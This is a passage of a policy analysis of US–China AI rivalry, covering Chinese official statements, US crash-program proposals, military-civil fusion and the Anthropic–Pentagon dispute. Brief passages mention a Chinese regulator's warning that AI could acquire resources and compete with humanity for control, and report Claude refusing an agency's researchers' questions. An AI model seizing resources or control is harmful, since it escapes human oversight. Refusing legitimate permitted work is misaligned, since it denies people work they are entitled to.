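Chinese officials talked more about catching up than about AGI. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. In September a top official described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. A foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" meant to hold back a rival.

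In July, by contrast, Xi used his first speech at China's main AI conference to present openness as the country's strategy. Loke, writing in the same collection as Graylin, thinks Xi was implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Xi may well believe that such a lead wouldn't be decisive, but a leader whose country was months behind would have reason to say so anyway.

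The most alarming phrase was 智能爆发, which Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, used in November. jacquesthibs translates it as "intelligence explosion," but some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean "intelligence burst."

These statements rule out the simplest version of the deployment reading, because several leading Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AGI and the government knows it. They don't show that the government has a crash program. The government could want Chinese companies to match each new American model without having any particular view about AGI.

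### What would tell the two readings apart

Besides official language, Chan proposed watching chip imports, open models and control of computing power. ChinaTalk would look for a radical centralization of resources and a change of tone in public statements.

| Observation | If Beijing mainly wants deployment | If Beijing is racing to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | It limits imports to help Chinese chipmakers | It lets labs buy as many as they can get |
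| Computing power | Many companies and cities keep their own | The state gathers it for one or a few labs |
| Best models | Labs keep releasing them for download | Labs keep them closed or secret |
| Money | It goes to many industries | It shifts toward giant training clusters |

Beijing made Chinese companies get approval to buy Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed the sales, and Chan counts this as evidence that China isn't racing. But Graylin found in July that leading Chinese labs still trained their models largely on better Nvidia chips, which they used through partners abroad. A racing government could therefore have turned down the H200 without losing much. The American rules of November 2026 are meant to make those better chips harder to reach. If the rules work and Beijing still limits purchases of the H200, that will be much stronger evidence that it isn't racing.

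Nobody has reported the state taking over the data centers of Alibaba or Tencent, but the Five-Year Plan calls for a national network to pool computing power and proposes exploring the construction of "ultra-large" clusters. Schaefer reads the network as an effort to get more out of scarce hardware. She adds that the plan also encourages organizations to move onto public clouds, because many state firms and agencies still run small data centers, which use chips less efficiently. The network would be more than an efficiency measure if it reserved the best chips for a single laboratory, rather than, for example, sending a hospital's work to an idle data center.

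Open models have become the least certain of Chan's three signs. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing their models. He thinks the lab leaders may not have heard yet, officials may disagree, or the planned limits may be narrow. Even strict limits would be ambiguous evidence of interest in AGI, because a government with no such interest might still want to stop giving away a valuable export.

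A Chinese government that wants to keep up with the United States but hasn't decided what to do after that is the hardest to recognize. While Chinese labs are behind, it would push them to go faster, and so would a government determined to reach AGI first. The two would start to behave differently only once the labs had caught up.

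## How Chinese analysts read American AI programs

Once Chinese labs have caught up, Beijing's decisions will depend partly on what its analysts think the Americans are doing. Since late 2024, American officials and advisers have twice compared AI projects to the building of the atomic bomb, and American companies have announced data centers that cost more than many countries spend on their armed forces. Chinese authors disagree about how much of this to take at face value.

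### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published the plainest call for an American crash program on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, it made 32 recommendations to Congress that year and put an AGI program first. The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders first.

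Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worked out that the rating would have given the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sold, on space in existing data centers, and even on electrical transformers, though it couldn't have seized anyone's property. Ball thought this came close to a command economy for anything useful in the race.

He then looked for the reasoning behind the proposal and found none. As far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report, which ran to nearly 800 pages and had a chapter that discussed Chinese competition in AI at length. He guessed that some of its authors had slipped the proposal in to see how people would react. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found a few more mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending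 the race. He found no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. He also found elementary mistakes, such as calling OpenAI, a company, "a closed model."

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the proposal to Reuters by saying that China was "racing towards AGI," the claim Lovely couldn't find support for. He also argued, as Martina and Tong report in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (2024), that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. A Chinese reader has more reason to worry about the second argument. If being first is worth that much, the United States should race even if China isn't, and nothing China does could disprove the argument.

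The recommendation could take effect only if Congress acted on it, and there is no public sign of the program it proposed. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the people who had done most to alarm Washington about Chinese AI, opposed the idea in a paper with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they warned that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack.

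People abroad could easily have missed how little authority the proposal had. Only advisers to Congress had proposed the program, but a week after the proposal came out, *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* (Valverde, 2024), an article on a Mexican business site, said that Congress was considering it.

A careful analyst in Beijing should have learned little from the recommendation about whether a secret American program existed. The Commission would probably have written the same thing either way, and a government that already had such a program would hardly want its advisers to ask for one in public. The recommendation was better evidence of what respected people in Washington were now willing to propose. Lovely noted that, of the two superpowers, only the United States had an official body openly calling for a militarized race. If the Pentagon ever issued a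 DX rating for AI, that would be much stronger evidence of a secret program than the recommendation, because Chinese analysts could see ordinary customers' chip deliveries being delayed while the government's orders were filled first.

### Stargate and the private boom

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump joined the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a venture to build data centers in the United States. They promised to invest $500 billion over four years. The money was private, and the sum looked less extraordinary after the four biggest American cloud companies announced $650 billion for 2026 alone.

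The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. Four companies planned to spend around twenty times that in one year. Spending on this scale no longer distinguishes a crash program from a business, because companies now spend this much to sell computing power and chatbots. An analyst who judged by spending alone would conclude that the United States already had several crash programs.

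At least one well-placed Chinese analyst does not treat America's private AI boom as a national crash program. Li Yan directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign specialists generally regard as an arm of the Ministry of State Security. Li argues in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025) that Washington had come to see that chip embargoes and growth led by the biggest technology companies were not enough to keep it ahead. In Li's account, private firms neglect slow, expensive basic research, so the government had to fill the gap.

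If officials at the ministry share Li's view, they regard Stargate and its rivals as formidable but incomplete, and look to the American government for the missing part. It is far from certain that they do. Li's essay appeared in English on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website meant largely for foreign readers, and an analyst may give foreigners a more relaxed assessment than he or she gives a minister.

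### Genesis, read three ways

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described in the order as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project."

The mission aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to *The Genesis Mission*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, its laboratories and decades of federal research data in one platform, where scientists can train models, test hypotheses and run automated experiments. The order gave officials 270 days, or until August 2026, to show a first working version. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic were among the partners, but nobody had yet settled what they would do. The order provided no new money, so the department would have to take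 people and computers from its existing work.

Chinese authors read the same order very differently. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026), Xin, Yao and colleagues at a center for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai accepted Trump's comparison. They judged from the policy's "intensity and organizational scale" that it was a nationwide mobilization on the level of Apollo and the Manhattan Project, not an ordinary science plan. They thought it showed how urgent the contest had become for Washington.

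In an opinion piece for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang (2025) saw the Genesis order as a sign of American decline. In the 1940s the federal government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents, whereas under Genesis it has to ask companies for access to their data and negotiate over who owns the results. Zhang described this as a change from owner to tenant. He also counted the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times in the order, and took this to mean that Washington couldn't promise to pay for any of it.

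Li rejected the comparison for a different reason. The people who built the bomb had a single engineering goal and could concentrate everything on it, whereas progress in AI comes from many places at once and no government can keep the technology to itself. Li cited China's own advances under chip restrictions as proof that progress doesn't depend on computing power alone. Genesis also faced practical problems. The Trump administration was cutting research budgets while promising to transform research, the electricity grid was old, and agencies, universities and rival companies would have to share their secrets.

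On the facts, Li and Zhang have the better case. The order reassigns existing supercomputers without new money, which does not amount to a crash program. CSIS, which wants Genesis to succeed, is also worried about its funding. The Fudan reading is somewhat understandable, because the US president had put the comparison in a formal order, and a junior researcher would take a risk by telling Chinese officials to ignore it. Scholars who want Beijing to spend more on research may also find it useful to portray the US as mobilized.

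But the two dismissals are also convenient for a Chinese audience. Zhang describes a United States that can't afford its own plans. Li calls the AI contest a "protracted war," a term Chinese readers know from the lectures in which Mao argued that China, the weaker side, would win the war with Japan by lasting longer. Neither Zhang nor Li says much about what Genesis could become. Even if the current government only wants advances such as better batteries, a platform that connects national laboratories with the leading AI companies would be very useful to a later government that wanted a crash program.

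Like Li, Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering expects a long contest. At a conference in Chengdu in January 2026, he called AI competition a marathon with a blurred finish line, as Ma reported in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (2026) for the Global Times. Wu thought the winner would be the country that spread AI most efficiently through its economy, rather than the one that made a particular breakthrough. People who believe this, like those who share Yao Shunyu's confidence in copying, have less reason to fear an American crash program.

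### A memorandum, and then a new name

*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), by the Fudan center, known as CGAIG, analyzes two documents that Trump signed in June 2026. On June 2 he signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI. Three days later he signed a memorandum directing the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024.

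The title describes a real change, but a foreign analyst has to interpret it carefully. The military had wanted more AI for years, and an order to adopt existing systems faster is much better evidence of how the United States would fight than of whether it is trying to build AGI. Biden had also given the agencies instructions on AI, so analysts should compare the new memorandum with his.

In September, the White House began calling AI "super intelligence." That autumn it used the term first in its dialogue with China, then for a voluntary accord with American companies and a new body inside the administration. Beijing avoided the term in its own statements, but that does not show how Chinese analysts understood it.

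Chinese analysts would be wise to drop some of their old indicators. Suppose that before the change, an analyst in Beijing judged an American official document about superintelligence to be three times as likely to appear under a crash program as without one. If he started at 10%, one such document would take him to 25%. After September, the word appeared in all kinds of documents, including an agreement among companies to police themselves. The likelihood ratio fell to about 1, so the same document should leave him at 10%. A keyword search tool would keep flagging these documents as before unless somebody changed its settings.

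A Chinese analyst should also be wary of counting the Commission's recommendation, the Manhattan line in the Genesis order and the new name as three separate signs. All three partly reflect the same habit in American politics, where officials who want attention for a technology compare it to the biggest thing they can. Counting each in full would repeat the mistake of the analyst who counted one data-center boom three times.

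### ChatGPT as a threat to the party

ChatGPT alarmed Chinese officials more obviously than any of these government programs did. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong, who studies how the Chinese side sees the AI contest, argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) that the chatbot's success predictably made people in China afraid of falling behind the United States, but also made them fear that the Communist Party's hold on ideas would weaken.

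The second fear, less familiar to Americans, is that a chatbot trained by an American company, mostly on foreign text, might explain Chinese history or Taiwan in fluent Chinese in a way no Chinese newspaper could. This could happen even if the company had no political purpose and only wanted to sell subscriptions. The party controls what people read mainly by controlling publishers, broadcasters and websites, but a chatbot composes a new answer for every user, so there is no editor for officials to call.

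Two academics at Huaqiao University, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, set out a version of this worry in *A Reshaped World?*, an article on ChatGPT and national security. They expected leadership in AI to strongly influence which countries held power, because the leader would set technical standards, raise its productivity and gain more control over information. They are not officials, and Chinese leaders may not read their work. But Chinese regulators have acted as if they had similar worries. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* describes the detailed technical standards that Chinese companies must now meet to keep their chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers.

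Zeng describes what followed as a security dilemma. China tightened its rules for generative AI while pushing its own companies to get better at it, and DeepSeek's success then frightened the Americans. In Zeng's account, China's initial concern was partly defensive, and its response included building a rival product that Americans could reasonably find threatening.

If Zeng is right, Washington couldn't reassure Beijing just by promising not to build AGI. Ordinary American chatbots would still worry the party, and China would still want strong models of its own. Some of what Americans see as racing would therefore continue even if both governments gave up on AGI.

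In an earlier article in *International Affairs*, Zeng (2025) found that Chinese strategists admired American AI a good deal. The Chinese military treats American ideas and practices as a model, and American success makes its members anxious about their own shortcomings. They talk more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it. Few of them would agree with officials in Washington who say that China is already ahead.

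### What the minister of state security wrote

Scholars' views matter only if they resemble what leaders think, and outsiders can seldom compare the two. The best opportunity so far is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on September 13, 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of China's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses AI's dangers.

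Chen named six risks. He put political security first, warning that "hostile forces" could use fake videos and automated commenters to spread rumors and set people against one another. He then listed cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, the difficulty of governing a society full of algorithms, and changes in warfare.

Most of these dangers involve the United States, though Chen often left it unnamed. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reads his fourth danger as a criticism of Washington. He wrote that "relevant countries" were using national security as an excuse for blacklists, technology controls and closed AI systems that kept others from advancing. In discussing cyberattacks, he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On warfare, he cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, where he thought AI had moved from a supporting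 role to a leading one.

Chen worried about things American companies had already released and weapons American forces had already used, and an American drive for AGI is not one of the six. His focus was similar in April, when he described military AI in the party journal Qiushi as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

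This is fairly good evidence that fear of a secret American AGI project did not dominate the ministry's public thinking in 2026, but weaker evidence about its private thinking. Chen was writing for officials and companies who have to protect their networks, and would have had little reason to tell them what his service suspected about an American laboratory. He cannot have overlooked advanced AI altogether, since the internet regulator had warned in 2025, according to Mint, that AI might one day make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources for itself and compete with humanity for control. But the regulator described this as a danger of the technology, whoever built it.

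American analysts can find support in Chen's article for either of their theories about China. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates a passage in which Chen wants China to use its ability to mobilize resources nationwide, which sounds like a crash program. In the same sentence, Chen calls for an emphasis on applications, which sounds like AI+. He also wants closer monitoring of AI trends, with early warning of risks. He was mostly describing a way to find security holes and publish advice for companies, although the phrase "early warning" is an uncomfortable reminder of Operation RYAN's search for signs of attack.

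Outsiders interpreted his tone differently. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the article showed that Beijing regards foreign AI models as an active threat and discusses AI safety in terms of adversaries. Kyle Chan thought it reflected a wider belief that China must move faster to use AI to find software flaws and defend itself. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima 2026), a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, quotes both men. The two readings are compatible, which is worrying because a ministry that feels threatened by Mythos will want a similar model of its own, and Americans who hear about it won't know whether China means to repair its own software or break into theirs.

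### What might wake Beijing

Many Americans assume that China has not yet grasped what AGI would mean but eventually will. This assumption is part of the plot of "AI 2027," a narrative forecast published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, China recognizes the importance of AGI in mid-2026, concentrates its AI research around one company, and steals a model from the United States.

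Chinese websites covered the forecast within a day but often left out China's role. An article on Sina Finance and The Paper, two mainstream outlets, gave the timeline month by month and said that AI might take over the world, but it omitted every Chinese event and the race between the two countries. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, a discussion of the forecast had about 155,000 views within days, and users discussed the race quite freely. Many objected to China being cast as the villain. Some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy, and one placed it within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. A blogger on Tencent's news site asked, with a smiley face, whether China had woken up ahead of the forecast's schedule.

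Censorship is a weak indicator of how China's leaders view AGI. They might block stories like this one if they came to see AGI as a matter of national security, and in 2025 they left the forecast's own website open to Chinese readers. But the story also includes a coup against the Communist Party, which an editor worried about his job would cut without being told to. Most of the other posts had tiny audiences, and censors rarely bother with those. The coverage itself is also weak evidence about the government, and its writers have no evident connection to policymakers.

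Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked people during a two-week trip to China what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent AI project led by the US government would do so fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that anyone who wants to preserve the American lead should avoid talking about a Manhattan Project for AGI, or else combine one with much stricter export controls.

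Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build an enormous data center in six months and fill it with chips if it decided to centralize them, and that it hadn't tried. If Patel was right, the United States might start a race with a crash program and then lose it.

But Todd's evidence is a single suggestion from someone he didn't name, and other travelers' reports have been just as hard to use. The physicist Steve Hsu returned from Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 and described "quiet confidence" among the people he met. The writer Gwern, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, took this to mean that nobody in China wanted an AI race because China could always catch up later. But Hsu mostly described confidence that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. People with that confidence might stay out of a race or enter one expecting to win.

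Events have since tested Todd's idea a little. Genesis was a prominent project led by the American state. Its founding order referred to the Manhattan Project, and its purpose was American leadership over China. Four months later, the Chinese government gave AGI half a sentence in its Five-Year Plan. Either a slogan without money isn't enough to provoke a reaction, or Chinese analysts read the order as carefully as Li and Zhang did.

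The Chinese government has repeatedly acted in response to AI systems that did something new. AlphaGo's victory came a year before the 2017 plan, ChatGPT came a few months before the Politburo called for general AI, and Mythos came just before officials pushed Chinese companies to match it. Private companies built all three without needing a declaration from Washington. Even if American officials followed Todd's advice and never mentioned a Manhattan Project again, the next model from an American company might still undo the effect of their restraint.

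## When private AI firms are taken for arms of the state

Chinese officials have treated AI systems built by private American companies as advances by the United States, and many Americans saw DeepSeek's R1 as China's achievement. This can be a mistake, because a company's model or data center is evidence of its government's intentions only if the government directs the company. If the government merely has free use of the company's work, that work adds to the government's capabilities but doesn't show what it has decided to do. This creates an attribution problem, since analysts have to judge how much control a government has over a company before they can infer much about the government's intentions from what the company builds.

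Suppose a company builds a giant computing cluster. If the government decides what the company builds, the chance of seeing such a cluster is 50% with a crash program and 10% without one. If the company decides for itself, the chance is 50% either way, because it wants the cluster to sell chatbots. An analyst who starts with a 10% estimate of a crash program and is sure the government is in charge should raise that estimate to 36%, which is above the one-third threshold for racing in the worked example. An analyst who starts with the same estimate but sees only a 20% chance that the government is in charge should raise it to about 12%. The two analysts could therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agree about everything in the satellite photographs.

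### What military-civil fusion asks of companies

Many Americans think China's private AI firms are arms of the state because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford thesis, traces the idea of fusion to the 1950s, when Mao wanted arms factories that could also make civilian goods. Hu Jintao called for "fusion" in 2007, Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016, and a central commission began to coordinate it in 2017.

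For private companies, the new rules were mostly permissions. In 2005 the State Council let them compete for defense research and manufacturing contracts, and in 2015 the armed forces opened a website to advertise what they wanted to buy. Neither step requires a company that makes chatbots to sell them to the army. In 2016, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production, according to an official figure that Kot cites.

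Chinese AI firms seem keener to do military work. The CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and looks closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But their contracts averaged about $170,000 and totaled $100.8 million, while those of state-owned firms averaged about $747,000 and totaled $242.9 million. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won 90 contracts, the most of any company.

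Probably only a tiny share of private AI companies supply the army, even though almost three-quarters of the army's repeat AI suppliers report no state owner. Kot cites a very generous count of 1.4 million AI-related firms with money from government venture funds, while only 1,560 organizations of any kind won even one of the contracts.

The notices leave out classified purchases, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the firms that look private have informal or hidden ties to the state. Still, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* finds the army's public requests strikingly explicit about sensitive technology, probably because the army wants to reach commercial firms outside the usual defense industry. These requests suggest that the army can't count on private help, since it would have less need to advertise if it could order any company to help.

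### How much control the party has

A company that has never sold anything to the army might still have to obey the government. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist in and cooperate in national intelligence work in accordance with the law." American officials often treat this as a duty to do whatever the security services ask. Huawei has denied that the law could make it put back doors in its equipment, and a lawyer could read "in accordance with the law" as a limit. Kot thinks private companies have very little legal recourse if they object. He is probably right, but the article covers intelligence work, so it would be an odd basis for ordering a company to build AGI.

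The party also has people inside companies. In 2018 the government required every company listed on a domestic exchange to set up a party cell, and in 2019 the party encouraged all private firms to set up cells and pay for them. Some scholars think this has changed what private companies say more than what they do.

"Golden shares" give the state more direct power. State bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, the stake let the internet regulator appoint a board member who can reportedly veto what appears on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. This gives the state control over content, which the party has long cared about, but it doesn't show that the official could also tell ByteDance's engineers which AI models to train.

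State investment is a poor indicator of state control because it is common. Among Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first, and private investors then took that investment as a recommendation. An analyst who treated every state investment as a sign of state control would flag much of the industry.

Founders' fear of the government probably matters more than the cells or the shares. Other Chinese founders know that Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, disappeared from public view after regulators stopped his finance company's share sale in 2020, and that he resurfaced in 2025 at a meeting with Xi. The government can probably get almost any specific thing it asks a company for, but it can't direct a company's research without officials who know what to ask for, and by Graylin's account it had no such officials in DeepSeek's case.

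### From sorting customers to controlling a country

Kot's main argument is that outsiders' ability to tell civilian from military technology depends on the country as well as the technology. Washington, for example, has worried much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's rise. Kot calls the country's part in this "country-level distinguishability" and thinks it falls when a state has more control over business and when civilian and military industries mix.

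He then follows American export policy. After China entered the Korean War, Washington treated the whole Chinese economy as a military one and kept up a sweeping embargo until 1971. In the 1980s it wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union, so it sold the Chinese army torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells. The Tiananmen killings of 1989 ended those sales. American companies still wanted to sell computers to Chinese businesses, so Washington tried to sort civilian customers from military ones. Under rules from 1996, the power limit for computers sold without a license was three and a half times as high for civilian buyers in China as for military ones.

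Sorting buyers made sense only if the two kinds were really different. China's market reforms encouraged Americans to think they were, sometimes wrongly. In 2005, a research institute belonging to CETC, the military electronics company that won the 90 AI contracts, formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defense contractor.

Under Xi, Washington stopped believing that it could tell private Chinese firms from arms of the state. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American firms' technology sales to the foreign organizations it names, had 132 Chinese entries for military uses in May 2019 and 712 by March 2025. The chip controls of October 2022 went further, covering all of China. The Pentagon, which keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, has since added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Asia Times.

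Kot's history fits his theory but doesn't prove it, and he warns that a single case can't show that the theory holds elsewhere. Under Xi, relations with the United States got worse while China's civilian and military industries grew closer, so it is hard to say which change led Washington to tighten its controls. The 1980s suggest that relations matter more. Many Chinese arms factories were then moving into consumer goods, which made civilian and military firms harder to tell apart, yet Washington was selling China weapons. Kot accepts that distinguishability hardly matters between countries whose military interests align. Washington also had other motives, and its main official reason for listing Huawei in 2019 was the company's alleged breach of sanctions on Iran.

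Countrywide controls treat every Chinese company as a potential military supplier, and they may also encourage companies to become one. When Washington distinguished between civilian and military buyers, a Chinese company that stayed away from the army could buy better computers. Now it can't get the best American chips either way, so it has one less reason to turn down military work.

### What a Chinese analyst sees in the United States

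Kot notes that some scholars think the United States mixes public and private institutions in its defense industry more deeply than China does. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, also disputes the common assumption that China is ahead in combining the two. He writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the US military probably leads the world in using private technology firms to adopt cloud computing.

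A Chinese analyst who judged American labs as Americans judge Chinese ones would find many ties to the military. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. The Chinese contracts in the CSET data that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, but that figure excludes secret work, and the American figure is a maximum.

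Kot lists signs that a company is close to its country's military, such as defense contracts and executives with military ties. By those standards, OpenAI is fairly close to the US military. An American would answer that US labs chose to do defense work and could stop. In 2026, one of them refused a Pentagon demand.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract at first required the Pentagon to follow Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* recounts that in January 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

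The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, or to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March it made the designation, which barred its contractors from using Anthropic's Claude models in their Pentagon work. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this designation unprecedented against an American company.

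The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case requires an "adversary," while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system.

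The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the second law without intending harm. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought these events made it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a battle. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

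Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

The dispute is good evidence that Washington doesn't direct its AI companies. A government in charge of Anthropic would not have had to negotiate with it for months, or removed Claude from its own systems when the talks failed. Refusing didn't ruin the company either. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Chinese regulators had stopped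 Jack Ma's public offering, though that dispute had nothing to do with the military.

But the Pentagon could turn to other labs. Shortly after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* notes. If four leading labs each had an even chance of refusing some demand and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse would be one in sixteen. Punishing the first to refuse probably makes that chance smaller. A Chinese analyst should therefore expect the American military to get a frontier model from some lab, but should not treat any one lab's plans as the government's.

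### How Chinese writers read the dispute

The most common reading in China was that the quarrel exposed instability in American AI, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. The Paper, a state-linked news site, presented it as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Social media users mostly enjoyed the irony that Anthropic, which had barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, now had a label that Washington had once reserved for companies like Huawei.

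Other Chinese publications used the dispute to question how free American companies are. An opinion piece in Beijing Review (2026), a state-run magazine, warned that governments may force private AI companies to become "extensions of state power," which is almost exactly what American officials say about China. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* cites the researcher Gao Lingyun, who thinks national security loses its moral authority as a reason for policy when governments define it arbitrarily. Jiang, a scholar quoted by the Fudan institute, was more worried that the Pentagon's demands could fuel a global AI arms race.

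To an analyst in Beijing, a lab's new data center is weak evidence about the US government if Washington and its labs are really at odds, but it is in part a government asset already if Washington can coerce the labs. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows which of these two readings its officials prefer. The second is useful propaganda whether or not they believe it, and the September ruling gave it more support than it had in March.

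### A test for one contract

An analyst can reduce the confusion by asking the same four questions about any military AI contract, in any country. The first two are about whether the government directs the company, the third is about whether the government can use the company's work at will, and the fourth is about AGI.

The American example is Anthropic's 2025 contract, and the Chinese one is iFlytek Digital's contract for a speech processing and translation system. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts in the CSET data, the most of any firm that reported no state owner. It once belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019 and that helped the Chinese government with surveillance in Xinjiang. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were behind the new owners.

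| Question | Anthropic | iFlytek Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company refuse? | Yes, at a high price | Unknown, though it bid for the work |
| Would it have built something similar anyway? | Yes, Claude has many civilian users | Probably, since speech software is iFlytek's specialty |
| Can the military use the product as it likes? | Not under the original terms | Unknown |
| Does the military get a say in the company's most advanced training? | No sign of it | No sign of it |

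Both contracts show that an army wants AI and has found a seller, but neither is much evidence of a drive for AGI. The answer to the third question would also be different for many Chinese models, because their makers release them for anyone to download. Both the Chinese and American armies can use those models at will.

An analyst is most likely to go wrong on the two unknowns. If he assumes the worst about them because the company is Chinese, every contract will look like proof of state direction. But the lack of public refusals in China isn't reassuring either. Outsiders only learned that Anthropic could refuse because it did so openly and then sued the government. A Chinese company that objected would have good reason to do so quietly, so outsiders would see much the same thing whether Chinese companies refused often or never.

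The last question matters most to anyone worried about a crash program. Either contract would have been strong evidence of such a program, regardless of who owned the company, if it had given the army first claim on the company's largest training cluster or paid for a frontier model that the company could sell to nobody else.

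## What exposed espionage does to threat perception

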